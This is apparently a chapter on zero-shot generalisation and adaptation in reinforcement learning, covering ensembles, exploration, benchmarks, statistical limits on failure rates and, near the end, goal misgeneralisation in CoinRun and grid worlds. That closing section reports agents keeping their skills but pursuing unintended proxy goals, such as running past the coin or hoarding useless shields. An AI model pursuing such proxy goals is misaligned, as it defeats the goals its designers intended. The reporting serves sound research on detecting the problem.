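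Ordinary training does little to encourage a policy that tries a second option when the first fails. Once an agent has learned the training levels, it is no longer uncertain about them, so trying a second option only loses reward. Supervised learning avoids this problem because a classifier gives only one answer per input, so the most likely answer is the best one. The problem arises when an agent can try again after seeing that an action failed.

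### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category, repeating with the same picture until it is right. In training, it can learn the correct category for every picture, so the optimal policy is to give that answer immediately.

Suppose the agent's training leaves three possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it always guesses the most likely label, it succeeds on its first guess half the time and never succeeds otherwise.

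A memoryless policy can do better by guessing at random. Let p_i be the probability that label i is correct, and q_i the probability that the policy guesses it. If label i is correct, the policy needs 1/q_i guesses on average, so the expected number is

p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + p₃/q₃.

To minimise this while the q_i add up to 1, the ratio p_i/q_i² must be the same for every label. Each q_i is therefore proportional to √p_i, which gives guessing probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The expected number of guesses is

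(√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.2)² ≈ 2.90.

A policy with memory can rule out labels that turned out to be wrong. It tries the labels in order of probability and needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.70 guesses on average. The table also includes other policies and a second picture, for which one of ten labels has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine are equally likely.

| Policy | Three labels | Ten labels |
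|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest label | fails forever on 50% | fails forever on 10% |
| All labels equally often | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| Each label as often as it is likely | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| Best memoryless policy | 2.90 | 3.60 |
| Likeliest label once, then any label at random | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Elimination | 1.70 | 1.50 |

Guessing each label with the probability that it is correct is no better than ignoring the probabilities, because every ratio p_i/q_i is then 1. Remembering only that the first guess failed helps more than choosing the best random probabilities.

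Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN agents on this game and tested them on new pictures. The agents did worse than modified versions that guessed at random after the first mistake or eliminated labels they had already tried. The networks had therefore learned something useful about the new pictures, but the policy kept repeating its mistakes.

The paper also proves that a deterministic policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still have a lower expected return than a random policy. Suppose there are two labels with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the game stops after N guesses. Always choosing the likelier label takes 0.99 + 0.01N guesses on average, while tossing a coin takes about 2, so the coin is better if N is above 101. If the game allows only one guess, however, the likelier label is the best choice. The argument matters most in environments where an agent can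 fail repeatedly, losing reward each time, and still recover.

### Randomness where policies disagree

A policy should act randomly only where the agent is uncertain. Suppose an agent has to cross a narrow bridge and then choose between two doors it cannot tell apart. It should vary its choice of door but not its steps on the bridge. An entropy bonus rewards randomness in both places, and Ghosh and colleagues show that such general-purpose randomness can fail.

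Their algorithm, LEEP, estimates that uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained policies:

1. Give each policy its own sample of the training levels.
2. Train each policy on its sample, with a penalty for departing from the combined policy.
3. To form the combined policy, take the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.

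Suppose two policies choose between left and right. If both give left a probability of 0.9, the combined policy does too. If one gives left 0.9 and the other gives right 0.9, the combined policy gives each 0.5. Policies trained on different levels are likely to agree about what the levels have in common, so disagreement is a sign that the training levels do not determine the correct action.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games, Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, and reported that it generalised significantly better than existing methods. But LEEP has no memory, so it only approximates the best memoryless policy. In the guessing game, it could at best reach 2.90 guesses, compared with 1.70 for elimination.

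### Exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, kept the idea of an ensemble but replaced random actions with purposeful exploration. A random walk in a maze mostly goes back and forth, whereas a lost person might follow a wall. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains a separate policy to visit as many different places as possible. This policy has a recurrent memory and receives more reward at each step the less the screen resembles earlier screens from the same episode.

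The exploring policy generalised much better than policies trained to win. With 200 training levels, its reward for exploring fell by 1.7% between training and test levels in Maze, while an ordinary agent's score fell by 38.8%. In Jumper, the figures were 8.5% and 27.5%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained for game rewards can memorise the route to each goal, whereas exploration does not depend on where the reward is.

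ExpGen combines the exploring policy with ten ordinary, memoryless PPO policies. If enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploring policy for a short, random number of steps, which may bring it to a place where enough of the ten do choose the same action. The table gives average scores on new levels for seven of the 16 games. IDAAC extends DAAC, which separates value prediction from the policy.

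| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, equivalent to 0.66 and 0.60 on Procgen's normalised scale. Hyper++, published two years later, scored 0.21 and 0.01 in the same games. ExpGen uses eleven networks, so it needs much more training than a single agent, but extra training alone does not explain its lead. When Zisselman and colleagues doubled PPO's training steps, its raw score in Maze reached only 5.8, equivalent to solving 58% of mazes.

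Most of ExpGen's improvement came from how the agent explores. A version of ExpGen that took random actions when the ensemble disagreed scored 6.2 in Maze, slightly below LEEP. Training one policy on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward did better than PPO but worse than ExpGen.

In BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, IDAAC did far better than ExpGen. Zisselman and colleagues explain that some games mainly require a policy to ignore irrelevant details, such as colours, while in Maze and Heist the right actions depend on the level's layout. An ExpGen agent built from IDAAC policies scored 18.5 in BigFish and 7.2 in Heist, so the two approaches can be combined.

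The settings they chose support this explanation. For each game, they tuned the number of policies that had to agree, choosing eight out of ten in Heist, six in Maze, and only one in StarPilot, CoinRun and three other games. One policy always agrees with itself, so the agent never explored in those five games.

ExpGen adapts during the episode in a limited sense. Its exploring policy uses memory of where the agent has been to steer it elsewhere, which gives the agent another chance to succeed. The ten policies that pursue the reward have no memory, so they don't learn from a failed attempt and would choose actions in the same way if the agent returned to the same place.

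### The cube-solving hand

A policy can also learn to adapt when its designers set out to make it robust. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. Standard software chose the moves to solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out by rotating the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

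Training used an automatic form of domain randomisation, which keeps widening the range of simulated conditions. The policy, a recurrent network, received no description of the current conditions, such as the size of the cube, but could infer them from how the cube responded.

To test whether the policy learned within an episode, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips. The first flip took the longest. The average time then fell by about 1.6 seconds and settled at around 4 seconds. They calculated these times only from trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest conditions would have dropped out early and made even a policy that learned nothing seem to speed up.

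The improvement could still have a simpler explanation, since each trial started with the cube in a random position and later flips started from a better grip. The researchers therefore disturbed some trials after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

- **Erasing the memory.** The next flips took longer, and then the hand sped up again. Neither the cube nor the simulated physics had changed, so the policy must have been using information from earlier in the trial.
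- **Changing the physics.** The hand slowed down and recovered again, but it also failed more often than after losing its memory. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it was still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.
- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The hand never quite caught up with one that had the same kind of fault from the beginning.

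The slowdown after erasing the memory was much smaller than the delay at the start of a trial. Much of the 1.6 seconds therefore came from the better grip, and only part from learning about the environment. Erasing an agent's memory halfway through an episode is a useful test in general because it measures how much the agent's performance depends on what it has learned during that episode.

Akkaya and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, but on the real robot they measured only how far the policy got. In ten trials with sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed at least half of a standard scramble 60% of the time and all of it 20% of the time. A policy trained with a fixed, manually chosen range of conditions never completed half. These are zero-shot results because the real hand was a held-out environment and each trial allowed no practice. Some of the success may still have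 come from adaptation during the trial. They noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early on, which is consistent with adaptation, but they did not measure it.

### Objections and recent evidence

The epistemic POMDP argument shows that memory or randomness may be necessary, but not how often they are or that adding them will help. In an experiment by Zisselman and colleagues, memory was not enough. They hid the walls and goal of each maze, so the agent could see only its own position. A recurrent policy trained on 128 such mazes solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy on new ones. It had learned to use its memory to recognise which training maze it was in and then follow a memorised route. In ordinary mazes, adding memory to PPO changed the test score from 5.6 to 5.4.

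These results are consistent with the argument, which implies that ordinary training will often miss the best policy for unseen levels. They also show that a recurrent network alone is not enough to fix this. The cube-solving hand also had a recurrent network, but it trained on a constantly widening range of conditions, where memorising each case was presumably much harder than learning to identify it.

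LEEP's low scores in several games are not necessarily evidence against the argument either. In Miner, it scored 1.1 on new levels while PPO scored 7.8, but it also scored only 1.9 on its training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO. LEEP had failed to learn the game, so the result is weak evidence about whether randomness helps on unseen levels.

A deeper objection is that the uncertainty comes from the learner, not the level. A Procgen maze is fully visible, and a policy that had learned to find routes could solve it without memory or random moves. With more training levels or a network better suited to planning, P(M | D) would concentrate on fewer environments, leaving less to find out during the episode. This is compatible with Ghosh and colleagues' claim, which concerns agents with limited training. But the best response to a poor score may be to train on more varied levels rather than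 to use a policy that explores.

Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration can also be dangerous, because a single wrong action can be disastrous in some environments. They propose that the agent also predict how good each action is and avoid those that look unsafe. This helps only if the predictions are reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Keshari (2026) compared sampled and greedy actions. In Heist, the sampled policy solved about 29% of new levels and the greedy policy only about 5%, as the claim about randomness would predict if greedy policies repeat their mistakes. But greedy actions did better in some other games, and the sampled policies were also random for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the level, including PPO's entropy bonus, so this is only an indirect test of the claim.

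*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) studies recurrent memory in agents that must pursue new goals when observations are noisy or sometimes missing, or when the dynamics have changed. The observations in these tasks are incomplete, so memory could help even an agent with unlimited training. For fully visible environments, the epistemic POMDP argument implies that the benefit of memory or randomness on new levels should shrink as the number of training levels grows.

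## Results that compare the two goals directly

The agent that does best on its first attempt in a new environment may not do best after practice. In the *Sonic* benchmark, the zero-shot score levelled off during joint training, but the score after fine-tuning kept improving with further joint training long after that. That experiment used only one algorithm, so it could not show whether agents rank differently on the two goals. Few studies test both goals under one protocol, and in the best known of them, several agents never learned the basic task.

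### Six control tasks with altered physics

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues compared ordinary agents with agents designed to be robust and others designed to adapt. They used six simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and making a two-legged and a one-legged robot walk (HalfCheetah and Hopper).

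Each task has three versions. In the default version, the physics never changes. In the random version, every episode draws two or three physical properties from a range around their default values. In the extreme version, each property comes from above or below that range. The table shows the values for Hopper.

| Property | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
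| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Agents trained for 15,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes. Packer and colleagues counted how often an agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, because a heavier robot uses more energy and so earns a different reward for the same walk. They calculated three scores:

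- **Default** is the success rate after training and testing on the default version.
- **Interpolation** is the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
- **Extrapolation** combines three success rates: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. It is their geometric mean, so complete failure in one of the three gives a score of zero.

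### Training on the worst environments

The robust approach looks for one fixed policy that copes with every variation. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, do this by training on the environments where the policy currently does worst. If R(π, M_c) is the expected return of policy π in environment c, EPOpt maximises

E_c[ R(π, M_c) | R(π, M_c) ≤ y ],

where y is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of environments. Suppose policy A scores 90 in nine environments out of ten and 0 in the last, while policy B scores 75 in all ten. A has the higher average, 81 against 75. With ε at 0.1, only the worst environment counts, and B wins by 75 to 0.

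In Packer and colleagues' version, the agent plays 100 episodes for each update, each in a newly drawn environment. For the first 100 updates it learns from all 100 episodes, because Rajeswaran and colleagues found that concentrating on the worst ones from the start made learning unstable. After that, it learns only from the ten with the lowest returns.

Rajeswaran and colleagues had tested EPOpt on a hopping robot whose torso mass varied. Policies trained by a standard method on a single mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. The EPOpt policy succeeded almost uniformly at every mass tested, and lost almost no performance by being more cautious. The full method also adapts to the target environment by running the policy there, using Bayes' rule to work out which simulated physics best explains the result, and training again on that. Packer and colleagues tested only the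 robust training, without this adaptation step.

They chose RL² as the adaptive approach, which carries a recurrent network's memory from one episode to the next. RL² trained on 7,500 pairs of episodes, with the same physics in both episodes of a pair. They scored only the second episode, so the agent had one episode to adapt. A policy that remembers nothing from the first episode should do equally well in both, so scoring only the second does not disadvantage the other agents.

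### Scores for robust and adaptive agents

The table gives average success rates over the six tasks as percentages. A2C is a training algorithm that learns a policy and a value prediction together, as PPO does, but without PPO's clipping rule.

| Agent | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | no memory | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
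| PPO | no memory | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt-PPO | no memory | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL²-A2C | recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL²-PPO | recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

EPOpt-PPO was best at interpolation, plain A2C was best at extrapolation, and both versions of RL² did much worse. Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalise better overall than the specialised ones.

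The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. PPO without memory never succeeded on the default version of Pendulum. Without Pendulum, PPO's average extrapolation score is 58.0 and A2C's is 58.4, so the 15-point difference between them almost disappears. EPOpt's advantage over PPO at interpolation comes almost entirely from Pendulum and Hopper. When Packer and colleagues combined EPOpt with A2C instead, the combination solved only 2.5% of default episodes.

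Values outside the training range can be easier than values inside it. In MountainCar, A2C scored 84% at interpolation and 90% at extrapolation. Many of the extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push, which makes the hill easy to climb.

### Why RL² scored so low

In the default version, the physics never changes, so there is nothing to adapt to, yet RL²-A2C succeeded in fewer than half of the episodes. The agents had failed to learn the tasks themselves, so RL²'s scores do not show that adaptation is useless.

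Packer and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of episodes per trial, where a trial is the sequence of episodes over which RL² keeps its memory.

| Episodes per trial, RL²-A2C | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 28.0 |

A longer trial gives an agent more to learn from, but it gives the network a longer sequence to train on. In CartPole, the interpolation score fell from 100% with one episode per trial to 0.06% with two. An agent that could balance the pole in its first episode did not need a second, so the drop must come from training. Recurrent PPO also did badly without RL², which suggests the recurrent network was part of the problem.

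The fairest comparison is on the tasks that RL² did learn. In Pendulum and HalfCheetah, RL²-A2C matched recurrent A2C on the default version. Its extrapolation scores were 82% and 41%, against 80% and 43% for recurrent A2C. These results show no clear benefit from adaptation, though two tasks are a small sample. Packer and colleagues also did not compare the first episode of a trial with the second, which would have shown directly whether RL² was adapting.

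### Retuned recurrent agents

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argue that recurrent agents had a poor reputation because they had been poorly implemented. They gave the policy and the value prediction separate recurrent networks, since agents with a shared one failed to learn two simple tasks. They also replaced PPO and A2C with algorithms that learn from stored experience, and tuned how much history the network trained on. Their agents performed about as well as specialised methods, or better, in 18 of 21 environments taken from earlier papers.

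Two of those environments were Packer and colleagues' Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Hopper, the retuned recurrent agent matched EPOpt-PPO at interpolation and beat it at extrapolation, with a success rate of 29% compared with 21% for EPOpt-PPO in the original study. Unlike EPOpt, the recurrent agent does not need access to the simulator's physical properties in training. Shortening its history from 64 time steps to 5 raised its extrapolation success rate to 42%. A few steps may be enough for the agent to infer how a robot responds, or short sequences may be easier to train on.

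This weakens the case against memory but does not settle which approach is better. Ni and colleagues changed the training algorithm as well as the network, so the lead over EPOpt-PPO is not due to memory alone. Their agent also used its memory only within an episode, so its score is zero-shot. Nobody has yet shown on these tasks how much a well-tuned agent would gain from a second episode.

Another result from Ni and colleagues shows how much tuning matters. On a simulated cheetah with varying density and friction, they compared the recurrent agent with MRPO, a method that trains for the worst case. The recurrent agent was trained for the average case but still did better than MRPO in the hardest 10% of test environments. It also beat an agent that was told the hidden properties. Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, and Ni and colleagues attributed this result to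 running the informed agent with settings tuned for the recurrent one. If tuning can matter more than access to the hidden properties, it could also matter more than the difference between a robust method and an adaptive one.

### Zero-shot play and fine-tuning on Atari variants

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, measured both generalisation and adaptation from the same trained networks. Many Atari cartridges held several versions of a game, which players selected with switches on the console. The researchers used all 72 versions of *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* and *Freeway*. They trained a Rainbow agent on the default version of each game for 200 million steps, then tested it on the other versions, first with no further training and then after fine-tuning for 10 million steps. For comparison, they also trained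 agents from scratch for 10 million steps.

In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score achieved by an agent trained for 200 million steps on that version alone.

| Change to the default game | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switch on | 99.9 | 100.7 | 51.2 |
| Random vehicle speeds | 54.9 | 73.7 | 65.6 |
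| Thick traffic | 1.4 | 91.2 | 23.0 |
| Thick traffic and random speeds | 6.8 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| Thicker traffic, difficulty switch on | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

With thick traffic, the default agent was almost useless at first but reached 91% after fine-tuning. With random speeds, it started at 55% and reached only 74%. Ranking these two versions by zero-shot score would therefore give the wrong order for an agent that can practise. Over all 15 altered versions of *Freeway*, the rank correlation between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores is only about 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

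The zero-shot score was also a poor predictor of how much the earlier training helped. After 10 million steps in thick traffic, the fine-tuned agent was 68 points ahead of the one trained from scratch, but with random speeds it was only 8 points ahead. The default agent must have learned something useful for thick traffic that did not show up in its zero-shot score.

These rankings show that neither score can be used in place of the other. However, they compare environments for one type of agent, so they do not prove that two agents would swap ranks depending on the score used.

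The results from the other two games are harder to interpret. Rusu and colleagues also fine-tuned the default *Space Invaders* agent on the default game itself, and its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. The agent had nothing new to adapt to, so much of the improvement on other versions may come from extra training or different training settings. In one timed version of *Breakout*, an agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps beat the reference agent, which had trained for 20 times as long, so a percentage of the reference score means little there.

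The adaptation budget was also larger than it appears, because the researchers tried 18 combinations of settings with two random seeds each on every version and reported the best three agents. This search used 360 million steps of experience in the new environment. A robot that can be fine-tuned only once would probably score lower.

### Changed rules in Tape

*TAPE* (Pan, January 2026) is a benchmark that isolates changes in the rule governing the environment. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and has 32 steps to turn them all to 0. At each step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is one of 256 possible rules and stays fixed during an episode. The test uses 30 rules that never occurred in training.

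Only one of the agents, PEARL-DQN, explicitly tries to identify the current rule, by inferring a description of it from recent experience. The table gives the percentage of episodes solved, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Agent | Training rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with altered training observations | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| DQN with contrastive learning | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| PEARL-DQN | 7.4 | 4.8 |
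| DQN | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| PPO | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

The agents rank in almost the same order in both columns, and PEARL-DQN did no better than DQN. However, all the agents failed more than nine times out of ten, which is too close to complete failure for the ranking to mean much. Some successes need no skill, because under rule 0 every cell becomes 0 at the next update whatever the agent does. Pan gives no score for random play, so it is unclear how much of the 4–8% success rate was due to skill.

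A planner that knew the rule and searched a limited number of moves ahead solved 18.7% of episodes. In a smaller check on only the held-out rules, it solved 2 of 30 episodes (6.7%), barely better than the learning agents. Of those 30 rules, 22 produce chaotic behaviour, and the planner solved none of the 22. The drop from training to held-out rules may therefore be partly because the held-out rules are harder. Pan's second measure, the distance from the goal at the end, adds no information because it equals 1 minus the success rate for every agent in the table.

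Pan wrote a controller that keeps a probability for every candidate rule, updates the probabilities after each step, and favours moves that reveal more about the rule. It solved 27.3% of episodes with training rules and 20.2% with held-out rules, so learning the rule during an episode is possible and useful. The controller had a large advantage because Pan had built in the form that the rules take.

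In a version with 16 cells and 16 steps, where every rule is solvable, agents that trained on many rules did much better. PEARL-DQN solved 35% and the DQN agent with altered observations solved 28%, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. PEARL-DQN also did better when the rule never changed, solving 95% against 1% on one chaotic rule. With only one rule there is no need to identify the rule, so PEARL's recent history must also help in some other way, and its lead with many rules can't be credited entirely to adaptation.

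### What pre-training can guarantee

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) compare the two goals mathematically in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*. They assume that training and test environments come from the same distribution, that all environments have the same states, actions and episode length, and that the expected total reward in an episode is at most 1. A policy chooses each action using only the current state and time step.

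A policy can be near-optimal in two senses. It is near-optimal *in instance* if, on average across environments, it does almost as well as the best policy for each environment. It is near-optimal *in expectation* if its average return is close to that of the best single policy for the whole distribution of environments.

Ye and colleagues prove that, without interaction, the first standard is impossible to meet for some families of environments. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent gets one choice per episode. The best policy for each environment earns 1, but any policy fixed in advance averages 0.5. More training doesn't help, because the agent can't tell which environment it is in.

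The second standard is achievable. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best single policy, with probability at least 2/3, after training on a number of environments proportional to

log N / ε².

N measures how many meaningfully different policies the agent can choose from. Halving the permitted shortfall requires roughly four times as many environments, as is usual in supervised learning. But in the example with the doors, the best single policy still earns only 0.5.

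**With interaction,** the agent plays K episodes in the test environment and can change its policy between them. Ye and colleagues measure its *regret*, the total return it loses compared with the best policy for that environment:

regret = E_c[ (V*(c) − R_1(c)) + ... + (V*(c) − R_K(c)) ],

where V*(c) is the best achievable expected return in environment c and R_k(c) is the agent's expected return in episode k.

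Their algorithm uses pre-training to collect a small set of policies, chosen so that almost every environment has a good one in the set, and records the return each should bring. In the test, it plays the policy with the highest recorded return and discards it if the actual returns don't match. Let n be the smallest number of environments that together make up more than 1 − 1/√K of the probability. The regret is then at most of order

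√(nK) · log K + n.

Without pre-training, the usual bound is of order √(SAHK), ignoring logarithms, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. A pre-trained agent can search through the environments it is likely to meet instead of everything it could do. This search is much smaller if there are 20 likely environments and a million states. Ye and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on √(nK) by more than a constant factor, however long it pre-trains.

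Another of their theorems constructs a family of environments in which even exact knowledge of the distribution reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 as K grows without limit. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, though it may seem to, because the earlier result assumes a fixed budget. With an unlimited budget, the agent's experience in the new environment keeps growing and eventually matters more than what it learned before the test, which stays the same.

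The value of pre-training, and so the ranking of agents, can therefore depend on the adaptation budget. This fits the result on the *Freeway* version with random speeds, where training from scratch for 10 million steps nearly matched fine-tuning. The theorems do not strictly apply to that version or to Packer and colleagues' extreme physics, because neither is a new draw from the training distribution. They also do not cover agents with memory. If an episode allowed two choices of door, a recurrent policy would collect the full reward in every environment without practice beforehand.

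## From test scores to trust in a deployed policy

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to rank agents. A company that wants to put a delivery robot into customers' buildings has to answer a different question, which is whether this particular policy will do its job in the next building. A good test score supports that conclusion only if four premises hold:

1. The test covered enough environments to rule out luck.
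2. The environments that the policy meets after deployment resemble those in the test.
3. The score reflects the goal that the designers intended.
4. The policy that runs after deployment is the one they tested.

### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of all environments. Testers draw n environments independently and run one episode in each. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

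p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials the limit is 0.99%. A policy that fails in 1% of environments would pass all 300 trials slightly less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended approximating this limit as 3/n to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications.

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
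|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Tests on real robots are usually near the top of this table. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a careful protocol with 50 trials per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. Even if a policy succeeded in all 50 hardware trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. To show that the failure rate is at most 1%, testers need 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same statistics to reinforcement learning policies and warns that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one. It suggests adding trials only while the policy still has a realistic chance of passing. Testers who do this need a statistical method designed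 for early stopping, because the formula assumes that they fixed n in advance.

The trials must also be independent. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose testers run 30 episodes on each of ten levels, and the policy either always succeeds or always fails on a given level. They have 300 episodes but only ten independent results, so the limit is 26% instead of 1%.

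A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. A robot with an independent 1% chance of failing on each delivery has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 deliveries.

Designers can also obtain a guarantee without holding back any environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) calculates an upper limit on a robot policy's average cost in new environments from a set of example environments. The designer first chooses a probability distribution over policies, P₀, without using the examples. Training changes it to a distribution P, from which the robot draws its policy. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

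average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the examples + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

N is the number of example environments, and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training moved the distribution from P₀. If N is 1,000, KL is 10 and δ is 0.05, the penalty is about 9 percentage points. A thousand successful trials on held-out environments would give a tighter limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore most useful when environments are too scarce to reserve any for testing. A better P₀ reduces the penalty, and *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses generative models to construct one.

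### When deployment differs from the test

All these limits apply only to the distribution from which the environments were sampled. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) makes this point about PAC-Bayes bounds, and it also applies to limits calculated by counting failures. If a generator never produces icy floors, a million successful trials put no limit on how often the robot falls on ice.

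Suppose a fraction w of the situations after deployment are of a kind that the generator cannot produce. If the policy's failure rate is p in familiar situations and q in the new ones, its overall failure rate is

(1 − w)p + wq.

If a policy fails at rate p in conditions its test generator covers and at rate q in other conditions, and those other conditions make up a share w of deployment, its overall failure rate is (1 − w)p + wq. With p at 1% and w at 5%, this could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%, depending on q. More trials from the same generator can tighten the limit on p, but they provide no information about w or q. An extrapolation test provides some evidence about q, though only for the conditions the testers thought to include. To estimate w, the testers need to know about the buildings, roads or patients the policy will encounter.

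Running a policy for longer than the test can create new conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents in a grid world where an agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, a problem that more 25-step tests would not have revealed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

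### The agents that ran past the coin

The agent in the monster game was still good at collecting shields after they had become useless. This failure is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization. In the original CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, so an agent gets the same reward whether it has learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

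These agents had trained on far more levels than the 16,000 in Cobbe and colleagues' largest limited set, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger percentages reduced it further.

A follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports success rates for the same kind of test. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly above the 55.50% baseline for getting it by accident. The baseline is high because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The paper suggests that the remaining difference may come from the agent's skill at staying alive. ACE, the paper's own method, reached 65.42%.

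To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent kept moving right and passed through. The goal that best fits this behaviour is therefore moving right, not reaching the wall. However, the part of the network that predicts value gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

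Other games produced other substitutes for the intended goal:

- **Position.** Agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- **Colour.** Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials.
- **A means to the goal.** Agents earned rewards for opening chests, which requires keys. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agents collected keys they could not use before opening the last chests.

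### Why a low return does not identify the problem

A low score on new levels can mean that a policy lacks the necessary skills or that it pursues the wrong goal. The table shows three hypothetical policies on one CoinRun level with the coin moved.

| Policy | Return in training | Return with coin moved | Behaviour with coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 10 | 10 | reaches the coin |
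| Wrong goal | 10 | 0 | avoids every obstacle and passes the coin |
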